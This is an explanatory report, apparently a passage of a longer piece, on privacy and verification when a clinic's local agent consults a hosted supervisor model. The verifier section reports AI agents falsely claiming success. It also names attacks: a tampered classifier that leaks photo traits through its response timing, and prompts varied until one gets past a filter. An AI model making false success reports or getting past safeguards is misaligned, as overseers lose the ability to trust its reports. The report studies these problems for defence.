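In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) measured this build-up for a different observer, such as an internet provider. The agents they studied run on the user's machine and research questions on the web, visiting 70 to 140 domains per question. The observer sees which sites the agent visits, in what order and when, but not the pages or the user's question. From these visits, a language model recovered over 73% of the question's content on the researchers'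 own similarity scale. After several sessions by the same invented person, it inferred up to 19 of 32 traits, including gender, religion and political views. Defences such as decoy questions and a narrower choice of sites made the attack 29% less effective on average.

A hosted model that directed this browsing would receive much the same sequence, and often the reasons for it. Which model starts the work therefore affects how much the provider collects. *AgBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal devices, identified 527 sensitive items in its tasks and counted how many reached a cloud agent. Exposure fell most when the local agent worked first and could finish some tasks alone. When a cloud agent was in charge, it received task files and reports from the local agent. Some tasks failed before the local agent had shared anything, which may explain part of the reduction.

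### What a request for help reveals

Letting the local agent work first reduces what the provider receives, but each request for help then reveals something about the task. The clinic's agent would probably ask for help more often with letters containing instructions such as "review once the scan is back" than with simple ones. Even a request with no readable content would then suggest that some patient is waiting for a result.

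*Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann, 2023) shows that the pattern of requests to a server can reveal a classifier's results. The study used small classifiers split between a sensor and a server, with the sensor passing on a case only when it was not confident enough to answer alone. In a speech test, the sensor alone handled 61.6% of the cases that the system recognized as "on", but only 33.4% of those it recognized as "off". If both words are equally common, a request to the server means "off" 63% of the time. Across ten tasks, an observer who saw only whether each case was passed on guessed the classifier's results correctly 1.85 times as often as by chance.

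Such hints also add up. Suppose a personal agent asks for help with a share a of its tasks when the user is ill and a share b otherwise. If it has done T tasks and asked for help with k of them, the odds that the user is ill become

prior odds × (a/b)^k × ((1 − a)/(1 − b))^(T − k).

If a = 40% and b = 20%, six requests in ten tasks multiply the odds by about 20, which raises a suspicion of 5% to 52%. To calculate this, the observer has to know both shares and the total number of tasks, and the formula holds only if the tasks are independent.

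The effect is weaker on real traffic because people differ in what they ask. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, studied 1.7 million real requests and routers that choose between a cheap and a strong model. The observer is someone like a company administrator, who can read the log of which model answered whom but not the messages. At least six of the eleven systems Chen surveyed can keep such a log with message content switched off, and two do so by default.

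RouteLLM, one of the routers, sent medical requests to the strong model 31 percentage points less often than other requests of the same length. It sent harassment and self-harm requests there 19 points less often, and sexual requests 10 points more often. Chen also tried to use routing choices to distinguish people who often asked medical questions from people who never did. Twenty of RouteLLM's choices gave an AUROC of 0.71 (0.5 is guessing). This was below the 0.75 target Chen had set in advance, and the models that labelled the medical requests had failed an accuracy check, so the medical results are exploratory. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the AUROC was 0.92, which Chen considers an upper estimate.

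Chen points out that when a system keeps sensitive requests on the device, its log marks every request that the gate classified as private. If the clinic's gate worked this way, anyone with the log could pick out the sensitive cases without reading any of the letters.

#### Hiding the decision

The device can disguise its decisions by making some of them at random. If the agent in the earlier example tossed a coin for half of its tasks and followed its real need for the rest, it would ask for help 45% of the time when the user is ill and 35% otherwise. Six requests in ten tasks would then multiply the odds that the user is ill by only 2.3. But the agent would sometimes go without help it needs and sometimes ask for help it doesn't need, though an unneeded request could contain an invented letter. *AVEC* (2025) uses this kind of randomization and proves limits on how much the choice to consult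 a remote model can reveal, but Chen notes that its evaluation was only a simulation.

The device can also use a different threshold for each type of case, so that it asks for help equally often with all of them. Kannan and colleagues found that this reduced the leak and kept accuracy within 0.4 points, but they proved that it gives no guarantee. A second version, which adds randomness, does give one. Chen tested a similar adjustment on RouteLLM and the other cost-saving router. It removed the gap for each topic when the topic labels were accurate, and about half of the gap when the labels came from a classifier that takes little compute. It lowered accuracy on a benchmark by at most 0.2 points.

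Fixing how many of each user's requests go to the strong model doesn't work as well. Chen tried a rule that sends exactly half of them there by making every second choice the opposite of the one before. The router still makes the first choice in each pair as usual, and an observer who looked only at those first choices got an AUROC of 0.73 after 20 requests, no lower than without the rule.

### What timing reveals

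Encryption hides the words of a message but not its size or timing. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, recorded the encrypted replies of 28 hosted models as they arrived piece by piece. They trained classifiers to distinguish 100 phrasings of a single question about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They project that if one conversation in 10,000 were about this topic, an eavesdropper on 17 of the models could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. Padding the replies, grouping tokens and adding fake packets each reduced the risk but did not remove it.

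The hosted model's provider learns nothing new from this attack, because it already has the text. The attack matters for a clinic that trusts its provider but not its network. A provider can learn from timing when it can't read the text, for example because the text is in a hardware-isolated part of a server that the operator can't look into. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, showed that a dishonest provider could learn about the inputs to an image classifier by tampering with the classifier beforehand. They trained it to stop at a particular layer when a photo had a chosen property, such as showing a white man, and then used the response time to infer whether a photo had that property. The attack found 71% of the photos with the property, and 79% of the photos it flagged had it.

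The provider could also infer things about the clinic's work from timing. In a system like MinionS, the device takes longer to reply when the local model has more text to read, so the provider could guess the length of a patient's file from the delay. If the clinic sends requests as each letter comes in, the provider can also see how busy it is. The clinic could hide most of this by sending a fixed number of requests at a fixed hour each day, adding invented letters when there are too few real ones. On days when there are more difficult letters than that number allows, the rest would have to wait or go to staff.

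## What protects the data once the provider has it?

If the supervisor has to read a whole letter, the clinic has to disclose it. The provider's servers then hold the text in readable form, at least while the model works on it. Most customers rely on the provider's promises about what happens to the text next. Special hardware can also block the provider's access to the text, and some forms of encryption let a server process it without decrypting it.

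### What the main providers promise

Providers have separate terms for businesses that use their API, the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests to the model. These terms don't cover an employee who pastes a letter into a personal chatbot account.

The three largest American providers make similar promises about training. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opted in. Anthropic's *API and data retention* rules out training on retained data without the customer's express permission, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* does the same for all the models Google manages on that platform.

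The providers do store some data, mainly to look for misuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, a June 2026 policy page, sets a normal limit of 30 days for API inputs and outputs. Anthropic's December documentation is slightly different, since it describes conversation content as not retained by default except with the most capable models. The table gives the usual terms in late 2026:

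| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud, ordinary Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal storage | Up to 30 days in misuse logs; some features store more | At most 30 days | Up to 24 hours in a cache; suspicious prompts up to 90 days |
| Zero retention | With OpenAI's approval | By agreement, with extra conditions for the Fable and Mythos models | The customer must turn off caching, avoid some features and have a contract that exempts it from prompt logging |
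| What the provider may still keep | Images flagged as possible child abuse | Flagged conversations, for up to two years | Queries sent to Google Search (3 days) or Google Maps (30 days) |

Zero data retention means that the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after it has replied, but there are exceptions that can matter to a clinic. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child abuse and keeps flagged images for human review, regardless of the customer's contract. If its classifier wrongly flagged a medical photograph of a child, a reviewer would see the photograph. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention, though these are labels and not the text itself.

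The agreement also doesn't cover some features. Anthropic's batch service would be the natural way to process 200 letters, but it stores jobs for 29 days, and neither zero retention nor Anthropic's health-data arrangement covers it. OpenAI's endpoint for hosted agents keeps their working state until the customer deletes it. Anthropic warns that its software doesn't normally block such features for customers with zero retention, so a request can succeed even when the agreement doesn't protect its data.

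### Stricter rules for the strongest models

The models most useful as supervisors have stricter retention rules. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

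Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative, which entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of this material and look for patterns such as stolen credentials or an agent breaking into a database. If they find one, the customer receives a report that contains neither prompts nor answers, and the customer's own staff investigate. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations. But customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a clinic would have to turn on each one it needed.

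OpenAI has built something similar. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a design in which automated systems look across related requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

These systems change what "zero retention" means. The provider no longer keeps a copy, but its software can reread the customer's copy. Keeping no copy protects a clinic well against a curious employee at the provider or a theft from the provider's archive. The clinic still has to trust that the software reports only what the provider says it does.

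OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice. One of two arrangements then replaces it. Under the first, OpenAI keeps the content encrypted, and its staff don't read it unless the law requires them to. Under the second, which OpenAI uses to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

Data protection also depends on which company sells access to the model. A clinic can buy Claude or GPT models through Google Cloud, which logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days for Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and four families of GPT models, including Astra. Approved customers can sometimes opt out. Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share this data with Anthropic for misuse monitoring, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. A clinic would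 want its contract to specify which description is correct.

### When a court overrides a deletion promise

All of these retention policies let the provider keep data longer when the law requires it. On May 13, 2025, for example, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times, which had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, had argued that the company was deleting conversations that could be evidence.

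The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without zero retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored. A clinic that sent letters through a standard API account that June would have lost the promised 30-day deletion, even though it had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but the company had to keep what it had already set aside. In November, Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

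Governments can demand stored data as well. In *A reasonably private agentic LLM stack*, Hegghammer (2026) notes that the US CLOUD Act reaches data held by American companies anywhere in the world, so a US warrant can cover letters that an American company stores in Europe. He uses a European provider that runs open-weight models with zero retention. Zero retention helps in both situations because a provider can't hand over text it no longer has. But a court could still order the clinic to produce any monitored conversations it keeps in its own cloud account.

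### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic would be the controller, and the model's provider would normally be its processor. Article 28 requires a contract between them. The processor may use the data only on the clinic's documented instructions, must keep it secure and confidential, and needs permission before passing it to another company. The processor must also let the clinic audit its practices, and must delete or return the data when the service ends.

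A processor that decides on its own to use the data for another purpose becomes a controller for that purpose. Safety monitoring could raise the question of whether the provider has become a controller, since the monitoring partly serves the provider's own interests.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using health data unless an exception applies, such as providing medical care. The clinic must also send only what the task requires, and it needs a legal basis for sending data outside the EU. OpenAI lets approved customers have their data stored and processed in Europe, but account details and usage statistics may still go elsewhere. Replacing names with placeholders reduces the risk, but the clinic must still treat the letters as personal data under the GDPR because it can reverse the replacement.

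In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most health providers and insurers. A company that handles identifiable health information for them is a "business associate" and must sign a business associate agreement, which limits how it may use the information and requires it to report breaches. The US Department of Health and Human Services counts even a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key as a business associate. The clinic must also make reasonable efforts to send such a company only the minimum necessary for the purpose.

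HIPAA's privacy rule does not cover information that no longer identifies anyone. Information can qualify in two ways. The simpler way is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including every date about the patient more precise than a year. The clinic could then send "six weeks after DATE-2", but not the actual start date. The other way is to have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

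Anthropic lets eligible organizations accept its standard agreement online, and its API then rejects most requests that use features the agreement doesn't cover. The clinic could easily break one of the agreement's conditions when its software makes the model answer in a fixed format, because Anthropic caches the description of that format separately, with less protection than the prompt. If the clinic restricted the answer to a list of patients' names, those names would be stored in the less protected cache. OpenAI's agreement does not cover live web search.

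### How encrypted Minions works

A contract gives the clinic someone to hold responsible after a breach, and hardware can make a breach harder. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a server designed to stop the server's operator from reading its contents. The model works on unencrypted text inside the enclave, and the machine encrypts the text whenever it leaves.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a prototype for the Minions project, whose original protocols sent extracts to the hosted model in readable form. They assumed that the cloud provider and the data center's operator might try to read the messages. They trusted the user's own device and the companies that make the chips, Nvidia and AMD. A session works like this:

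1. **Key exchange.** The device creates a new key pair and agrees on a shared secret with the enclave.
2. **Attestation.** The device asks the server to prove what it is. The server returns a report signed with keys that the manufacturers built into the chips. The report identifies a genuine AMD processor and a genuine Nvidia H100 graphics processor, both in their isolated mode. It also includes a fingerprint of the software that the enclave loaded, which the device compares with a published value.
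3. **Encrypted messages.** The device encrypts and signs each message. A counter in the message stops an attacker from resending an old one or changing the order.
4. **Work inside the enclave.** The processor decrypts the prompt only in its protected memory, the model produces an answer, and the enclave encrypts and signs it before sending it back.

The usual method for the first step, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. They start from two public numbers, say 5 and 23. The device secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The enclave secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The device then raises 19 to the power of 6, the enclave raises 8 to the power of 15, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 2. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper has no practical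 way to find the secret. Because each session uses new keys, someone who steals a long-term key later can't decrypt old sessions.

Key exchange alone doesn't identify the machine on the other end, so the device needs attestation. The device must also check that the attestation report comes from the machine holding the session's secret. Otherwise a dishonest operator could forward a genuine report from a different server.

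#### The measured delay

Attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, and encrypting the messages took only milliseconds. If the clinic opened a new session for each of its 200 letters, attestation would add 7 to 20 minutes. One session for the whole batch would need attestation only once.

The other source of overhead is encrypting the traffic between the processor and the graphics processor. This overhead is fairly fixed, so it matters less when the model has more work to do. On average across batch sizes, the enclave reduced the requests handled per second by 22% for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. With the larger model and a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, a reply took less than 1% longer. The overhead grew considerably when the server handled 32 or more requests at once, which is common in overnight processing but not in chat.

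These results show that speed is no obstacle for models with 32 billion parameters. But a clinic could run a model of about that size on its own machine, and a supervisor should be stronger than a model the clinic could run itself. Biderman and colleagues used one graphics processor, so they did not measure a frontier-sized model spread over many.

### What an enclave doesn't cover

A person with physical access to the server may be able to break the isolation. In October 2025, researchers including teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 to build between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the data passing between them, and used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with stolen keys can forge a report that passes attestation, and the researchers showed that this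 also undermines the checks on Nvidia's isolated graphics processors. Intel and AMD do not design these products to withstand such physical attacks. This is a serious gap for the clinic because the data center's staff, whom it is trying to avoid having to trust, have the easiest physical access.

Attestation also identifies the software without showing that it is safe. A program that has a bug, or that writes every prompt to a log outside the enclave, would still produce a valid fingerprint. Someone has to inspect the code behind the fingerprint and inspect it again after each update. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that the Minions prototype falls short of this. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where part of the software is closed, so its users had to trust Microsoft. Nobody had audited the prototype either, and its creators warn against using it for real work.

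The enclave does not hide the size and timing of messages or the customer's identity. If the model inside searches the web, its queries leave the enclave.

Frontier providers have only started to offer their best models this way. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began piloting a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. The service keeps prompts and answers encrypted except inside attested, isolated hardware. So most customers of the leading hosted models still have only the provider's promises to protect their data.

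A provider stores its customers' messages to detect misuse, which is harder if it can't read them. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that isolated hardware can help with both privacy and misuse detection, because automated safety checks can run inside it and no employee needs routine access. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. For instance, if an automated check wrongly blocks the clinic, the provider can't look at the letter to see what went wrong unless the clinic shares it.

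### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Cryptography can go further and keep the text unreadable even while the model works on it. With fully homomorphic encryption, the device encrypts the letter and keeps the only key. Given E(a) and E(b), the encrypted forms of the numbers a and b, the server can compute E(a + b) or E(a × b) without learning a or b. The device then decrypts the final result. Addition and multiplication are enough, in principle, to run a language model, though the software has to approximate some of the model's other steps. Each operation adds a little random error to the encrypted numbers, and the server must regularly run a computationally heavy procedure to clear it.

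A second approach, secure multiparty computation, splits the data among several servers. Suppose the device has to add 10 days to a six-week interval (42 days), keeping only the last two digits of every sum. It splits 42 into 88 and 54, which add up to 142, and 10 into 63 and 47, which add up to 110. The first server gets 88 and 63 and returns 51. The second gets 54 and 47 and returns 1. The device adds these and gets 52. Each server receives only random-looking numbers, which reveal nothing about the data unless the servers combine them. Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications, and a language model needs billions of multiplications per token.

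Neither approach depends on a chip maker or on who can enter the data center. The provider would still see how long the text is and when it arrives. The encryption also doesn't prove that the server ran the promised model, which would take another kind of cryptographic proof.

Biderman and colleagues describe the existing alternatives to enclaves as either lowering the quality of the answers or running several orders of magnitude slower. In 2023, a multiparty system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. That is around ten thousand times slower than a graphics card running a model of that size without encryption, which can produce dozens of tokens per second. At PUMA's speed, a 300-token comment on one letter would take 25 hours. Later systems are faster, but a frontier model is also far larger than 7 billion parameters.

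### Whom the clinic must trust

Unlike redaction or abstraction, all three kinds of protection let the supervisor work with the complete letter. They therefore don't weaken its ability to find a misread interval. They differ in who else could read the letter:

| Protection | Whom the clinic must still trust | What the supervisor can use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and retention terms | The provider, its staff and its security, and any court that can order it to keep data | The full letter | Little or no delay |
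| Enclave with attestation | The chip makers, whoever inspected the enclave's software, and people with physical access to the server | The full letter, readable only inside the enclave | 2 to 6 seconds per session, and under 1% more time in the best-measured case |
| Computing on encrypted data | The cryptography and the clinic's own device; with split data, also that the servers don't collude | The full letter, in a form the server can't read | A slowdown of thousands of times |

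A clinic that wants Claude Fable 5.2 to check its letters today has to choose the option in the first row. It could add some protection by removing details the check doesn't need, since a stolen or subpoenaed letter does less harm without a name and address.

The clinic could get the second kind of protection without waiting for the frontier providers by renting isolated graphics processors and running a large open-weight model on them. The best such model was only about three months behind hosted frontier models in Raschka's comparison. The clinic, or a company working for it, would choose the enclave's software and could publish its fingerprint. But a model of that size needs many graphics processors at once, which would be expensive for 200 letters, and someone would have to keep the software secure.

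## Which of a weaker model's errors does a stronger model catch?

Even a supervisor that receives every letter and the full trace will accept some wrong bookings and reject some correct ones. Its acceptance rate is the share of correct results it accepts, and its catch rate is the share of wrong results it rejects. A supervisor that approved everything would have an acceptance rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero, so neither rate is very informative on its own. Both rates also depend on which agent's work the supervisor is checking.

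### Weaker models make more obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters check one another's answers. Each model answered 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models. When judging, a model received the problem and the full solution but no answer key. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

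The strength of the model that wrote the answer affected the catch rate more than the acceptance rate. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder problems don't explain the difference, because the comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once. The acceptance rate was above 70% for most pairs and rose only slightly when a stronger model wrote the answers.

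Weaker models more often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never reach a final answer. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for such surface errors in nearly 99,000 wrong solutions, and found that they were rarer in solutions from stronger models. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so its wrong solution looks correct.

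Problem difficulty mainly affected the acceptance rate. Verifiers recognized correct answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones, while the catch rate showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where the ability to judge answers rose almost in step with the ability to solve the problems. On hard maths problems, the average of the two rates leveled off at about 65%, even for the best verifiers. On the easiest problems, a small and a large Qwen model both solved nearly everything but differed by about 10 points as verifiers, so being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee that a model will notice a subtle mistake in someone else's answer.

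These models are old, but the main pattern held when Zhou and colleagues tested a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and two smaller versions that reason at length before judging. The two reasoning models also caught more errors on easier problems, which is encouraging for a clinic whose letters are mostly simple.

### Why a better local model can leave just as many hidden errors

If the local model gets a share a of its results right and the supervisor's catch rate is c, the share of all results that are wrong but accepted is

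(1 − a)(1 − c).

Suppose the clinic compares two local models on its 200 letters. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the study:

| | Weaker local model | Better local model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bookings that are correct | 80% | 90% |
| Supervisor's catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong bookings | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong bookings caught | 28 | 8 |
| Wrong bookings accepted | 12 (6%) | 12 (6%) |

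The better model makes half as many errors, but the supervisor misses twice as large a share of them, so twelve patients get a wrong appointment with either model. The better model would still save staff time. If the supervisor accepts 90% of correct bookings, it would flag 26 of the better model's bookings for review, compared with 44 of the weaker model's.

In practice, the catch rate can drop more than in this example. Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of Llama's errors and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. At those rates, replacing Llama with Qwen3-32B would reduce the number of missed errors only if Qwen3-32B made less than about 39% as many errors as Llama. A much better local model could make that few errors, but a modest upgrade might not.

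Supervision can also make up for most of a weaker local model's disadvantage. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 scored 10.3 points below the 27-billion version. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. However, GPT-4o filtered 64 attempts at each problem, whereas the clinic's agent would normally produce one booking per letter.

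### Newer verifiers and agents

Checking an agent is harder than checking a maths solution because the evidence is spread over many steps. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a verifier around GPT-5.2 and tested it on Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. The verifier works in stages:

1. It writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did.
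2. It picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks the agent's claims against them.
3. It looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
4. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

On 140 runs labelled by people, the verifier caught 99% of the failures and accepted 68% of the successes. On 106 runs from another set of tasks, the rates were 92% and 69%. The second result is the better guide, because the researchers developed the verifier on the first set. The verifier agreed with the human labels about as well as the human labellers agreed with one another.

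A stronger model alone didn't achieve this. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager, an older verifier, its catch rate on the first set rose from 55% to 90%, but its acceptance rate fell from 76% to 56%. Much of the gain came from GPT-5.2 being stricter with both good and bad runs.

The same study offers a practical test of the 6% example. The researchers took three benchmarks that come with their own verifiers and ran both Fara-7B and an agent based on the much stronger GPT-5. They then used their new verifier's verdicts as the reference. The last column multiplies the share of runs that failed by the share of failures that the benchmark's verifier missed:

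| Benchmark | Agent | Runs that failed | Catch rate | Runs that failed but were accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 62% | 40% | 37% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 29% | 28% | 21% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 84% | 77% | 19% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 51% | 51% | 25% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 77% | 75% | 19% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 60% | 51% | 29% |

On all three benchmarks, the verifiers caught a smaller share of failures by GPT-5, the stronger agent, than by Fara-7B. On two of them, the difference was large enough that GPT-5 had more undetected failures, even though it failed less often. The figures for undetected failures are probably too high, because the reference verifier rejects some successful runs. At least two of the benchmarks' verifiers also used models weaker than GPT-5, whereas a hosted supervisor would normally be stronger than the agent it checks.

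These results are much better than those of Advani, whose five verifiers barely beat guessing at spotting false claims of success. Much of the difference is probably due to method, since Advani mostly asked for one overall verdict on a run, while Rosset and colleagues checked each criterion against particular screenshots. Advani's verifiers also rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as more suspicious than runs in which it falsely claimed success. A supervisor with this bias would flag a run that ended with "I could not find a date" and approve a wrong booking reported as "successfully booked".

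The evidence that exposes an error is often already in the trace. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically started less than a fifth of the way through the run. A supervisor that compared the agents' beliefs with their tools' output would therefore have had a contradiction to find in most of the runs. But Claude knew that every run had failed, so the study can't show how many false alarms such a supervisor would raise.

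### Missing steps are the hardest errors to notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared three types of error in explanations that led to moral judgments about pictures. They started with sound explanations and made one change to each. An omission removed an important step, a contradiction made the explanation conflict with itself, and a hallucination added a detail that was not in the picture or the text. They then asked models whether each explanation contained an error.

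In one test, the verifier judged 50 explanations of each type, five times each. It recognized the contradictions every time and the hallucinations in 95.6% of attempts. It recognized the omissions in only 28.4% of attempts, and it caught just 42.0% of them at least once in five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, five would have caught about 81% of the omissions. The verifier was therefore missing largely the same omissions each time, so asking again is a poor way to catch them.

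Omissions are probably harder to catch than contradictions or invented details because they leave nothing in the text to point to. People had the same difficulty in a study with 800 participants, noticing 69.0% of the contradictions but only 39.4% of the omissions. Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered explanations from six models.

At the clinic, the local agent might write, "The letter asks for a review in six weeks, so I booked 16 February." The arithmetic and quotation are correct, but if the letter also requires a blood test before the review, the agent has left out an essential step. A supervisor with the full letter could catch this if it looked for conditions the agent hadn't mentioned.

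The verifier's instructions make a large difference. Park and colleagues compared three versions. The table applies their rates to a batch of 200 bookings in which ten are wrong because of an omission:

| Instruction | Omissions found in the study | False alarms in the study | Wrong bookings caught, of 10 | Correct bookings flagged, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this contain an error?" | 31% | 20% | about 3 | 38 |
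| The same, with the three error types defined | 79% | 20% | about 8 | 38 |
| A specific request to look for missing premises | 90% | 50% | 9 | 95 |

Defining the error types more than doubled the catch rate without adding false alarms. With the more specific request, the verifier found a few more omissions, but it flagged half of the sound explanations and got worse at catching the other two types of error. The rates may be quite different for hospital letters, where it is often clearer what an explanation has to include. The clinic could list what to look for, such as a test that must come first, a second interval later in the letter, or an instruction to cancel an existing appointment. Like the tests that run on the device, this list would catch only the errors its writer anticipated.

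### Errors that both models make

The supervisor may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and grows as they coincide more often.

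Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families (groups of related models, such as Llama or Qwen). They trained simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

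Suppose the local model accepts 10% of false claims. The formula gives the following results for four possible supervisors:

| Supervisor | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept | Catch rate for the local model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 5% | 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% | 78% |
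| Same family, twice as accurate | 2.5% | 0.36 | 1.9% | 81% |

A supervisor that is wrong only 5% of the time can miss more than a quarter of the local model's errors. In this example, choosing a supervisor from a different model family helps, but halving the supervisor's error rate helps slightly more if the correlation stays the same.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit from mixing model families. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much a verifier's acceptance raised the chance that an answer was correct. The gain was largest when the verifier came from a different family and smallest when a model checked its own work. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. Training a model to reason made it worse at checking itself and other models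 in its family, but better at checking models from other families.

The two studies set different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Lu and colleagues gave the verifier the other model's solution, so familiar reasoning could persuade it. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same short claims without seeing each other's work. If persuasion is the problem, the clinic could have the supervisor read the letter and work out the appointment before it sees the agent's booking. A clinic that pairs a local Qwen model with Claude already has two model families, so it should choose its supervisor mainly for accuracy rather than further variety.

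Some errors are common to most models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers on hard science questions, but only a dozen questions were involved and the result wasn't statistically significant.

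*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely than weaker ones to give the same wrong answer as each other. Adding supervisors therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about two independent votes. If the clinic added a supervisor from another company, that company would also receive the letters.

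The clinic can test for shared errors without an answer key by asking both models whether a booking matches its letter and, separately, whether it fails to match. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written verdicts. It can't expose the rest, because two models that consistently misread "six months" as "six weeks" will give answers that don't contradict each other.

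### The supervisor's own mistakes

A supervisor that catches nearly every error can still create a lot of work. Suppose 190 of the clinic's 200 bookings are correct and the supervisor performs like the GPT-5.2 verifier on its second set of runs. It would catch about nine of the ten wrong bookings but also reject about 59 correct ones. Staff would have to review about 68 bookings to find the nine mistakes, which is still much less work than reviewing all 200.

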